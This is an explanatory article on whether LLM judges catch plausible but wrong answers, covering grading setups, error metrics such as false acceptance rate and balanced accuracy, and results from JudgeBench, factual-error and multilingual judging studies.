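# Can LLM judges tell when a plausible answer is wrong?

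## What is an LLM judge asked to do, and how are its mistakes counted?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and a program that compares strings can check a bare number but not a four-paragraph explanation. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human voters about as often as the voters agreed with each other. But the voters were choosing the answer they liked better, so this agreement doesn't show whether a judge notices when a well-written answer is wrong.

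A counting problem shows why a plausible wrong answer can be hard to spot. How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or 8? There are 16 multiples of 6 and 12 multiples of 8. Four numbers (24, 48, 72 and 96) are multiples of both, so the count is 16 + 12 − 4 = 24. Suppose one model replies only "24". Another writes four polished paragraphs that explain divisibility, count each set of multiples correctly, and add 16 to 12 to get 28. The long answer reads well throughout, and its only error is that it counts the four common multiples twice.

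### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

A judge's prompt is a text template. In single grading, where the judge scores one answer on its own, the template has slots for the question and the answer being judged, called the candidate answer. The rest is instructions on what to look for and how to format the reply, so that a program can extract the verdict. Zheng and colleagues asked for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) rewrote the prompt to cover only correctness, and their judge ends its reply with one of two labels, correct or incorrect. On the divisibility question, a judge that works properly labels 24 correct in one call and 28 incorrect in another.

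In pairwise grading, the judge sees both answers in one prompt and picks the better one or, if the designers allow it, declares a tie. The order of the answers affects the verdict more than it should. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that on LLMBar, a test set of paired answers, swapping the order changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, and 12 to 15% of those from the stronger MiniMax models. The usual precaution, which both Zheng and colleagues and Krumdick and colleagues took, is to run every pair in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts match. Pairwise verdicts are also relative, so one answer can win even if both are wrong.

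Designers then decide what else the judge sees. In reference-free judging, it sees the question and the candidate answer, with no correct answer to check against. In reference-guided judging, the prompt also contains an answer for comparison. One of the simplest prompts, in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), gives the judge the question, the reference answer, a list of acceptable variants and the predicted answer, and the judge returns a single word. When a program can make the comparison, it often runs before the judge. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses symbolic matching for mathematics answers, and the judge (OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna) grades only problems whose reference answer is a free-form description that no matcher can verify.

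The source of the reference matters. A verified reference is one that a competent person has written or confirmed, whereas a self-generated reference is the judge model's own unchecked attempt at the question. Solution-first judging is similar to using a self-generated reference, in that the judge works out its own answer before it uses the candidate answer. Zheng and colleagues wrote such a prompt for mathematics questions after GPT-4 had passed wrong answers to problems it could solve. For the divisibility question, a judge with a verified 24 in its prompt has to compare two numbers, while a reference-free judge has to find the missing subtraction.

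Many verdicts are used to compute benchmark scores, which estimate a model's ability from the share of its answers that the judge marks correct or the share of pairwise comparisons that the model wins. Developers also use judges to choose among sampled answers. For example, a model writes sixteen answers to one question, and the system returns the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling) or discards those that fail (rejection sampling). A verdict can also serve as a training reward, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever the judge accepts. Krumdick and colleagues note that alignment pipelines increasingly do this with reward models, which are related graders trained to predict human preferences.

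The effect of a judge's mistake depends on how its verdict is used. In a benchmark score, passing a wrong answer and failing a right one offset each other. When a system is choosing an answer for a user, failing a right answer does little harm if the batch contains another right one, but passing the wrong answer, 28, can lead the system to show it to the user. In training, each reward for the 28 answer reinforces a fluent four-paragraph response that leaves out a subtraction.

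### A good answer and a correct answer

Zheng and colleagues told the judge to weigh accuracy along with five other criteria: helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. The 28 answer has more depth and detail than the bare 24 and is no less relevant, so a judge could prefer it while following its instructions. Krumdick and colleagues' prompt rules this out by making correctness the only criterion. Scores from the two kinds of prompt therefore measure different things, even when the judge model is the same.

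The result that established the method's reputation is of the first kind. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions in categories from writing and roleplay to mathematics. Their 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 85% of the time, and the labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

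That figure does not show whether GPT-4 detects errors, because a judge could reach 85% agreement while missing most arithmetic slips or while catching nearly all of them. The judge is scored against human votes, so if it and a labeller both prefer the answer that arrives at 28, the pair counts as an agreement. Some of the questions, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no single right answer. Many pairs are also easy. Agreement ran from 70% when the two competing models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart, and a judge can get the uneven pairs right by recognising the stronger writer. The labellers' votes were also fairly open to change. When Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's reasoning in cases of disagreement, they called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to switch their votes in 34% of cases.

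Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. Krumdick and colleagues point out that the later benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench also rely on judges justified by their correlation with human preferences.

In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the replies of a policy chatbot for students from 0 to 2, once for groundedness (whether the retrieved text supports the reply) and once for correctness. Their agreement, measured by a weighted form of Cohen's kappa (explained in the next part), was 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness. GPT-5.4 had the retrieved text in its prompt, which is all it needed to check groundedness but may not be enough to check correctness. It also graded correctness more generously, averaging 1.44 against the humans' 1.24. These numbers come from one run of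 one small chatbot model, so they are suggestive at best.

### Counting the mistakes

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass a wrong answer, such as 28, or fail a right one, for instance because it is a bare "24" with no working. The false acceptance rate, which most papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. The false rejection rate, or false negative rate, is the share of right answers that it fails.

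A hypothetical judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 40%. The table shows its average counts on two batches of 100 answers.

| | 70 right, 30 wrong | 20 right, 80 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 66.5 | 19 |
| Right answers rejected | 3.5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 32 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 18 | 48 |
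| Agreement with the truth | 84.5% | 67% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 85% | 37% |

Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the truth, which in the first batch is 66.5 + 18 = 84.5 out of 100. Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck. The judge passes 78.5% of the answers, and 70% are in fact right. A judge that handed out the same number of passes at random would match the truth on 0.785 × 0.70 + 0.215 × 0.30 = 61.4% of them. Kappa is the gain over that level, as a fraction of the largest possible gain:

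$$\kappa = \frac{0.845 - 0.614}{1 - 0.614} \approx 0.60$$

A kappa of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In the second batch the questions are harder, and only 20 answers are right. The judge behaves exactly as before, but agreement drops to 67% and kappa to 0.35. It accepts 51 answers, of which 19 are right. A system that shows users a random accepted answer would be right 37% of the time. That is better than the 20% it would get without a judge, but much lower than "95% of right answers accepted" suggests.

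Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's accuracy on right answers (95%) and on wrong ones (60%), and random guessing would score 0.5. The judge scores 0.775 in both batches because each accuracy is computed on only one kind of answer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend using it to choose judges for this reason. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. They see less need for it in pairwise grading, where the labels are balanced anyway.

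A judge's rate of agreement with human experts can be very misleading when nearly all the answers are right. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts on about 91% of the items, and one that accepted everything would agree on 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback, which works out to about 82% agreement on the same mix. A ranking by agreement would therefore put it below a judge that accepts everything. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its rates on valid and invalid feedback, is 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for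 a judge with the 96% and 25% rates.

A newer judge leans the other way. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. They had computed the true values from a database, and only 20.4% of the answers were right. Without a reference, Opus 5.5 accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones. Its agreement was 84.9%, its kappa 0.557 and its balanced accuracy 0.79. These three figures are close to the invented judge's in the first column of the table, although that judge accepts 40% of wrong answers and almost never rejects a right one. Even a good summary measure therefore doesn't show which mistake a judge tends to make, so readers need the false acceptance rate to know whether it catches errors.

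Benchmark scores can hide a judge's mistakes. When Han and colleagues added retrieved passages and query logs to the prompt, Opus 5.5 put the overall accuracy of the answers at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, even though it rejected 33.2% of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers were about four times as common, so each kind of mistake moved the score by roughly seven points and the two nearly cancelled. The mistakes of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, did not cancel. Without a reference or passages, it accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and reported an accuracy of 62.1%.

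Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the general relation. If a share $\theta$ of a model's answers is right, the share $p$ that a judge will mark correct is, on average,

$$p = \theta \times (1 - \text{false rejection rate}) + (1 - \theta) \times \text{false acceptance rate}$$

For the invented judge this gives $p = 0.40 + 0.55\,\theta$. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 51%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 78.5%, so a true gap of 50 points shrinks to 27.5. The judge overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below about 89% and understates it for those above. If both error rates are known, solving the formula for $\theta$ recovers the true accuracy, which for the first model is (0.51 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 20%.

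The correction is valid only if the judge's error rates hold for the answers being graded, and they may not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.69 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and about 0.55, barely above chance, on those from Gemma 3 12B. (Fiedler reports Youden's J, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale.) Using the error rates from one model's answers to correct the other's score could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The invented judge's flat 40% is also a simplification, since a real judge may catch 28 in a one-line answer but miss it in a four-paragraph one.

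## How are judges tested on correctness, and how well do they score now?

MT-Bench, the set of human votes that established GPT-4's reputation as a judge, barely distinguishes judges that catch errors from judges that miss them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on it in March and April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched the human votes 83.2% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost two years newer, matched them 84.9% of the time. On JudgeBench, where every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

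This is partly because voters often can't check the answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a question is hard and time is short, people tend to favour the answer that sounds more plausible or is longer. It proposes judging answers first on whether they respond to the request, then on whether they are correct, and on style only between answers that pass both tests. By this standard "Barcelona", though wrong, is a better reply to "What is the capital of Spain?" than "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question.

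Some earlier tests did have objective labels. RewardBench, a 2024 collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, includes right and wrong mathematical proofs and working and buggy code. But the best reward models had already reached 97% on those parts, and Tan and colleagues suspected that the models had trained on some of the same data.

### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

JudgeBench starts from hard questions that have a known answer and a program to check it. GPT-4o answers each question several times, and the program marks the attempts. Tan and colleagues keep only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and pair a right attempt with a wrong one for each. For example, they would keep the divisibility question if GPT-4o answered 24 in ten attempts and 28 in six. They reason that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle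 to tell its right attempts from its wrong ones.

Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they read alike. If they came from different models, a judge could score well by recognising the stronger model, or badly by favouring its own writing.

The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, the reasoning puzzles and competition mathematics from LiveBench, and the programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The checking programs sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its formatting, which would have put two correct answers in a pair. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade the attempts as well and dropped those where its grade differed from the program's, which left 350 pairs.

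As usual, the judge sees each pair in both orders. It gets the point if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. It gets nothing if it picks a different answer each time. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing, but a judge that guesses would average 50% only if it picked the same answer in both orders. A judge that guessed independently each time would average 25%, and one that always picked whichever answer came first would score zero.

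### The original scores

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge got right. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt asking for the better answer, and 56.6% with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which tells the judge to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini also used the Arena-Hard prompt.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
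| Number of pairs | 154 | 98 | 56 | 42 | 350 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

The coding column has only 42 pairs, so GPT-4o's two coding scores differ by a single pair. o3-mini, one of a newer generation of models that write out long reasoning before they answer, came out in January 2025, after the benchmark's first release. It scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort. So within months of JudgeBench's release, it was no longer true that strong judges barely beat guessing on it.

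The five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. Even the smallest, with about 2 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-4o. The comparison favors them somewhat, because a reward model scores each answer separately and so can't lose points for giving a different verdict when the order of the answers changes. On coding, four of the five scored exactly 50%.

Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the questions themselves. Each model's accuracy as a solver was close to its accuracy as a judge. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. But the results varied by domain. All four models were better at judging mathematics than solving it, and better at writing code than judging it. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the right program in only 64.3% of the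 pairs.

### Scores in 2026

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tested another 21 judges, all open-weight models. On JudgeBench, Kimi-K3's overall verdicts were 93.5% accurate. The researchers also tried replacing each judge's overall verdict with a combination of narrower ones. They had the judge compare the two answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and factual accuracy, and combined the results using weights fitted to labelled examples. This improved accuracy on most of their datasets, but on JudgeBench it lowered the average from 73.2% to 70.9% and Kimi-K3's score to 80.5%.

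The scores come from 154 test pairs held out from a collection of 617. Kimi-K3's 93.5% therefore means it judged 144 pairs correctly, four more than Qwen3.6-27B. The collection probably combines the original 350 pairs with a second set of 270 that Tan and colleagues made from Claude's answers.

| Norman and colleagues, 350 pairs | Score (%) | Cao and colleagues, 154 pairs | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
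| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4 | Kimi-K3 | 93.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6 | Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | Llama-4-Scout | 59.7 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because both studies counted a single verdict per pair and so didn't penalise judges for inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the newer test and 50.9% or 56.6% in the original, so roughly 10 to 16 points of the apparent progress may come from the prompt and the scoring. Comparisons within the left-hand column are fairer and still show large progress, with GPT-4o missing a third of the pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro fewer than 4%.

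The order at the top is less certain because it depends on the metric. Norman and colleagues use a percentage that excludes ties, but by Cohen's kappa, Opus 4.6 (0.875) is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.841). They also incorrectly describe JudgeBench as including creative writing.

Neither a recent release date nor a large size guarantees a good judge. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, scored only three points above GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters, scored ten points below Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion. Differences in how much the models reason before answering might explain some of this, as they did for o3-mini.

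*RankJudge* (2026) found a similar mismatch using synthetic multi-turn conversations. It rates judges on a scale like that used for chess players. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1510, below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 1959. GPT-5.5 scored 1867, but it had written and verified the test items, which may have helped it.

Most questions in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%, according to *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026). Only 658 of these 1,753 questions test factual accuracy or mathematics. The rest test relevance, formatting and safety. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns against comparing these four-way scores with scores from the original RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers.

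The same warning applies to the RewardBench 2 scores in *JudgeProfile*, because Cao and colleagues turned the questions into pairs. Kimi-K3 scores 94.4% on these pairs, but a judge that picks the right answer over each wrong one at that rate would rank it first among four only about 84% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

### What a high pairwise score leaves untested

Exactly one answer in each JudgeBench pair is right, which helps the judge a lot. The solutions that reach 24 and 28, for example, agree until the last step, where only the first subtracts the four common multiples. That difference shows the judge which step to check. A judge given only the 28 solution has to detect the missing subtraction without a second answer to compare.

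A pairwise test also checks only the ranking. Suppose a judge gives the 24 solution 9 out of 10 and the 28 solution 8. It has ranked the pair correctly, but a system that accepts any answer scoring 7 or more would accept both. A judge could therefore get every pair right and still have a false acceptance rate of 100%. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any judge in the table, made many mistakes of both kinds when it graded the solar-cell answers one at a time, although those questions were very different.

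Judges may also score well because they have memorized the answers. Tan and colleagues chose LiveBench and LiveCodeBench partly because their questions were too new for models to have trained on. But the 350 pairs have been public since October 2024, so a model trained later may have been trained on the questions and their answers. A judge that has memorized the correct answer can pick the right solution without finding the error in the other one.

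The mistakes in JudgeBench's first set of pairs are also GPT-4o's, from 2024. Better models seem to make errors that are harder to spot, and the second set, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, gives some evidence of this. The method selects questions that the model writing the answers finds difficult, so each model should do worse when judging its own pairs. Claude did, scoring 44.8% on its own pairs and 64.3% on GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%).

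*IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether judges notice when an answer breaks an instruction, likewise found that judges did worse as the answers got better. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.609 with the correct ordering, compared with 0.755 for humans. Because the benchmark tests instruction following, these results are only indirect evidence about factual and logical errors.

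Judging accuracy closely tracks solving accuracy, so the 2026 scores may mostly show that new models can solve the old questions. They are weak evidence of how well a judge does on questions it can't solve. Rerunning the JudgeBench method with a 2026 model writing the answers would test that better. It still wouldn't measure a judge's tendency to favor polished answers, since the paired answers share a style. RM-Bench tests for this tendency by pairing plain right answers with elaborate wrong ones.

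### When the wrong answers are broken

New test sets carry their own risk, because their makers often have a model write the wrong answers and may never read them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a serious case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one faithful and one false answer about each of 500 Turkish passages, and three judges had to pick the faithful one. One judge, GLM-5.2, was right about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an existing English test, so it appeared to be 32 points worse in Turkish.

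The effect first appeared with 50 items and was still there with 500. Ballı then had Gemini 3.5 Flash write the answers instead of DeepSeek, and GLM scored 100%, compared with 61% on 200 of DeepSeek's items. It now looked as though GLM had a specific problem with DeepSeek's writing.

DeepSeek's answers contained almost no writing to judge, because a single setting limited its output to five tokens (pieces of words), both when it judged and when it wrote answers. Five tokens are enough for a verdict of "A" or "B", but the limit cut the answers off after about two words. Gemini ran through separate code without the limit, so the control experiment that replaced DeepSeek with Gemini as the writer also removed the fault, and its results supported a false explanation. Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's answers were about two words long and Gemini's about forty-five, but had made the difference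 part of a theory of why weaker judges struggled.

Reading the items finally revealed the problem. Of the supposedly false answers, 81% began with cut-off filler such as the Turkish for "of course", 12.2% were identical to the faithful answer, and the rest were fragments. Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out filler. GLM then judged all 80 regenerated items correctly. The repaired test is sound but very easy, so it can't show which judges are good at finding subtle errors.

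In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure for deciding whether an output is correct. Ballı argues that a test set has a low-effort oracle if a fixed rule creates its wrong answers. For example, a program changes a number in a right answer, and comparing the two texts confirms that they differ. In a trial with 50 sentences, Ballı deliberately left 20 unchanged, and the comparison found all 20.

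*BabelJudge* (2026) builds its items this way, by altering numbers, deleting names, and cutting, shuffling or repeating sentences. But comparing the texts shows only that the answer has changed, and an answer may still be true after its sentences are shuffled. Errors made by rule can also be unnaturally easy to spot. For example, if a program changes the final answer from 24 to 28 but leaves the correct working in place, the solution contradicts itself.

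JudgeBench avoids much of this trade-off. It uses wrong answers that a model wrote, so the mistakes are natural, and each answer can still be checked mechanically against the known one. This works only for questions with checkable answers, and the formatting problem shows that even then the mechanical check needs to be verified.

For other questions, someone has to read the items. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 for every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any results, and reporting the average length of the answers, the share that copy the right answer, and the share that are fragments or filler. If a fraction $p$ of the items is broken, the number needed for a 99% chance of seeing at least one is

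$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.01)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one broken item, a reader needs to check 13 items if 30% of the set is broken and 44 if 10% is. Twenty items are enough to catch a widespread problem like Ballı's, but if only 5% of the set is broken, someone who reads twenty has a 36% chance of seeing none of the broken items.

Even when wrong answers are complete and truly wrong, their length or formatting can distinguish them from correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred answer often has its final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "Answer". A judge could score well there by looking for the box. One way to find such clues is to test whether a simple program that uses only length and formatting picks the preferred answer more than 50% of the time.

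## How often do judges miss factual errors?

A judge that works through the four-paragraph solution to the divisibility question can notice the missing subtraction, even if the problem is new to it. A factual error often can't be found this way, because the rest of the answer is consistent with it. Suppose two models are asked when the astronomer Ole Rømer announced that light travels at a finite speed. One correctly answers 1676. The other answers 1667 and adds an accurate account of how he timed the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io. Nothing in that account conflicts with 1667. A judge that doesn't know the date can catch the error only through some related fact, such as Rømer's move in 1672 to Paris, where he made the announcement.

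*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns this into a general hypothesis: a reference-free judge has no source of truth beyond its own ability to answer the question. The hypothesis covers questions with a single right answer, where the judge has no marking guide or outside evidence. In a simple version of the model, the judge picks its own answer from $k$ options, is right with probability $c$, and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches. Its false rejection rate is then $1-c$. If its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, its false acceptance rate is

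$$\frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

A judge that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly would reject 30% of right answers and accept 10% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A judge that guesses ($c = 0.25$) would score 0.50.

A judge that worked this way would reject right answers at least as often as it accepted wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on the solar-cell questions, whose answers came from a database that few models could recite. The smaller judges that Han and colleagues tested on the same answers accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones. Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and rejected 41.1% of the right ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.57. Qwen3-8B accepted more than half of the wrong answers and rejected only 22.4% of the right ones. A pattern like Qwen3-8B's has two likely causes. The judge may share the candidate's misconception, since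 questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too, or it may accept claims it cannot check.

### Credit for answers the judge can't check

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tests for this generosity in three languages and in two stages. The calibration stage tests what the judge model knows about the task it will grade. The sensitivity stage measures how its verdicts depend on whether the prompt contains a reference answer and where that answer appears. On the Rømer question, the calibration stage would show whether the judge can produce the correct answer, 1676, unaided. The sensitivity stage would show whether its verdict on the wrong answer, 1667, changes when the prompt includes 1676 as the reference.

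Without a reference, the LLM judges in Kranti and Vajjala's study tended to give wrong answers credit. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings. A judge may simply follow whatever reference it is given, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the earlier one was wrong. The researchers therefore compared a subset of the verdicts with human labels, and the changes generally agreed with those labels.

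The 85% is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to a typical task, and it isn't a false acceptance rate. If nearly all the flips went from correct to incorrect, as the over-crediting implies, the judge first accepted at least 85% of the answers and then rejected almost all of them, so few of those answers can have been right. A judge that over-credited answers just as readily would flip far fewer verdicts on an easy task, because there would be fewer wrong answers to accept.

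Judges are similarly lenient when they score on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models, including the specialised judges Prometheus-v2 8B and Selene-1 70B, rate single responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most responses look strong on their own. If the 1676 and 1667 answers both get 9 out of 10, no pass mark will separate them.

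A supporting explanation can make judges miss more errors. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that accept images as well as text. When a plausible explanation accompanied a right answer, the judges' false rejection rate fell by about 11 percentage points on average. But they became similarly reluctant to reject wrong answers, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones showed no clear gain. Empty text in the form of an explanation had a small effect in the opposite direction, so the judges seem to have responded to specific claims supporting the answer, which a judge without the relevant knowledge can't verify.

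In one comparison, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.645 for a judge with neither a reference nor the source knowledge, 0.852 with the source knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges without a correct reference agree well with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. This supports Kranti and Vajjala's recommendation to grade a sample with references before trusting a judge without them.

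### The same questions in 23 languages

Translating a question can change how much a judge is able to use without changing the facts. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) made two items from each of 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. One item proposed the right option, and the other proposed a wrong option that was chosen at random but kept the same in every language. The judge saw the question, all four options and the proposed answer, and had to say whether that answer was correct.

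The comparison covers three judges. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, ran with reasoning switched off, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 ran at low reasoning effort, so some of the difference between those two may come from reasoning rather than knowledge. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. Low-resource languages are those with comparatively little text available for training.

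| Language | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.6 | 89.9 | 97.3 |
| Hindi | 88.6 | 77.8 | 96.1 |
| Albanian | 92.9 | 87.1 | 96.6 |
| Welsh | 87.8 | 80.9 | 96.8 |
| Burmese | 83.8 | 66.4 | 94.9 |
| Yoruba | 74.9 | 68.8 | 93.1 |
| Mean of 7 low-resource languages | 84.4 | 76.1 | 95.6 |
| Mean of all 23 languages | 89.6 | 82.9 | 96.1 |

GPT-6.1 is good at this task in every language, and its worst score (Yoruba) is close to Jev's best ones. On the simple model above, a judge that could answer 94% of the questions would score 96.1%, as GPT-6.1 does, and one that could answer 53% would score 68.8%, as Qwen does in Yoruba. Scores also vary a lot among low-resource languages. Jev does almost as well in Albanian, which is one of them, as in English.

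Liu and colleagues also tracked how verdicts changed between English and the other languages, which separates accepting wrong answers from rejecting correct ones. In the low-resource group, 8.25% of Jev's verdicts accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Since half the proposed answers were wrong, that is 16.5% of the wrong answers. The equivalent for GPT-6.1 is about 2%.

Together, these changes and the overall scores put limits on the error rates. In the low-resource languages, Jev accepted between 16.5% and about 27% of wrong answers and rejected between 4.5% and about 15% of right ones, so it leaned towards acceptance. The lower figures count only new errors, while the upper figures assume that every error carried over from English was of the type being measured. GPT-6.1 accepted at most about 9% of wrong answers in those languages.

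Qwen's new errors were mostly the opposite kind, rejections of right answers that it had accepted in English. In one example, all three judges handled a question correctly in English, but in Welsh Jev accepted the wrong option and Qwen rejected the right one. A developer who replaced Jev with Qwen might therefore see fewer false acceptances in some languages, but many more false rejections.

The language of the instructions doesn't seem to be the cause. When Liu and colleagues translated Jev's instructions into the language of the question, its balanced accuracy only fell from 89.39% to 89.21% across the 22 languages other than English. Either Jev misread some of the questions or it couldn't retrieve a fact in Yoruba that it could retrieve in English. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but the distinction matters little to someone relying on the verdict. The calibration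 stage that Kranti and Vajjala propose would need to use the language the judge will work in, because calibrating in English would overstate how well Jev can verify facts in Yoruba.

Other studies find that judges treat the same content differently in different languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, gave judges instruction-response pairs with the same meaning in different languages, and found that high pairwise accuracy didn't guarantee that a judge would score them the same in every language. Liu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that ratings are more lenient in lower-resource languages. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found that GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 10.7 to 14.4% of their pairwise verdicts when the same comparison appeared in Chinese or in mixed Chinese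 and English. That test measured judgments of instruction-following, not factual accuracy.

Jev's probabilities were somewhat predictive of its mistakes, which makes it much more useful than a judge that accepts every answer with the same confidence. When Liu and colleagues kept only the verdicts to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.9, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 98.5%, but only 47% of the items remained, and the ones left ungraded were probably harder. Sending roughly the least confident tenth of the items to GPT-6.1 raised accuracy to 92.7%.

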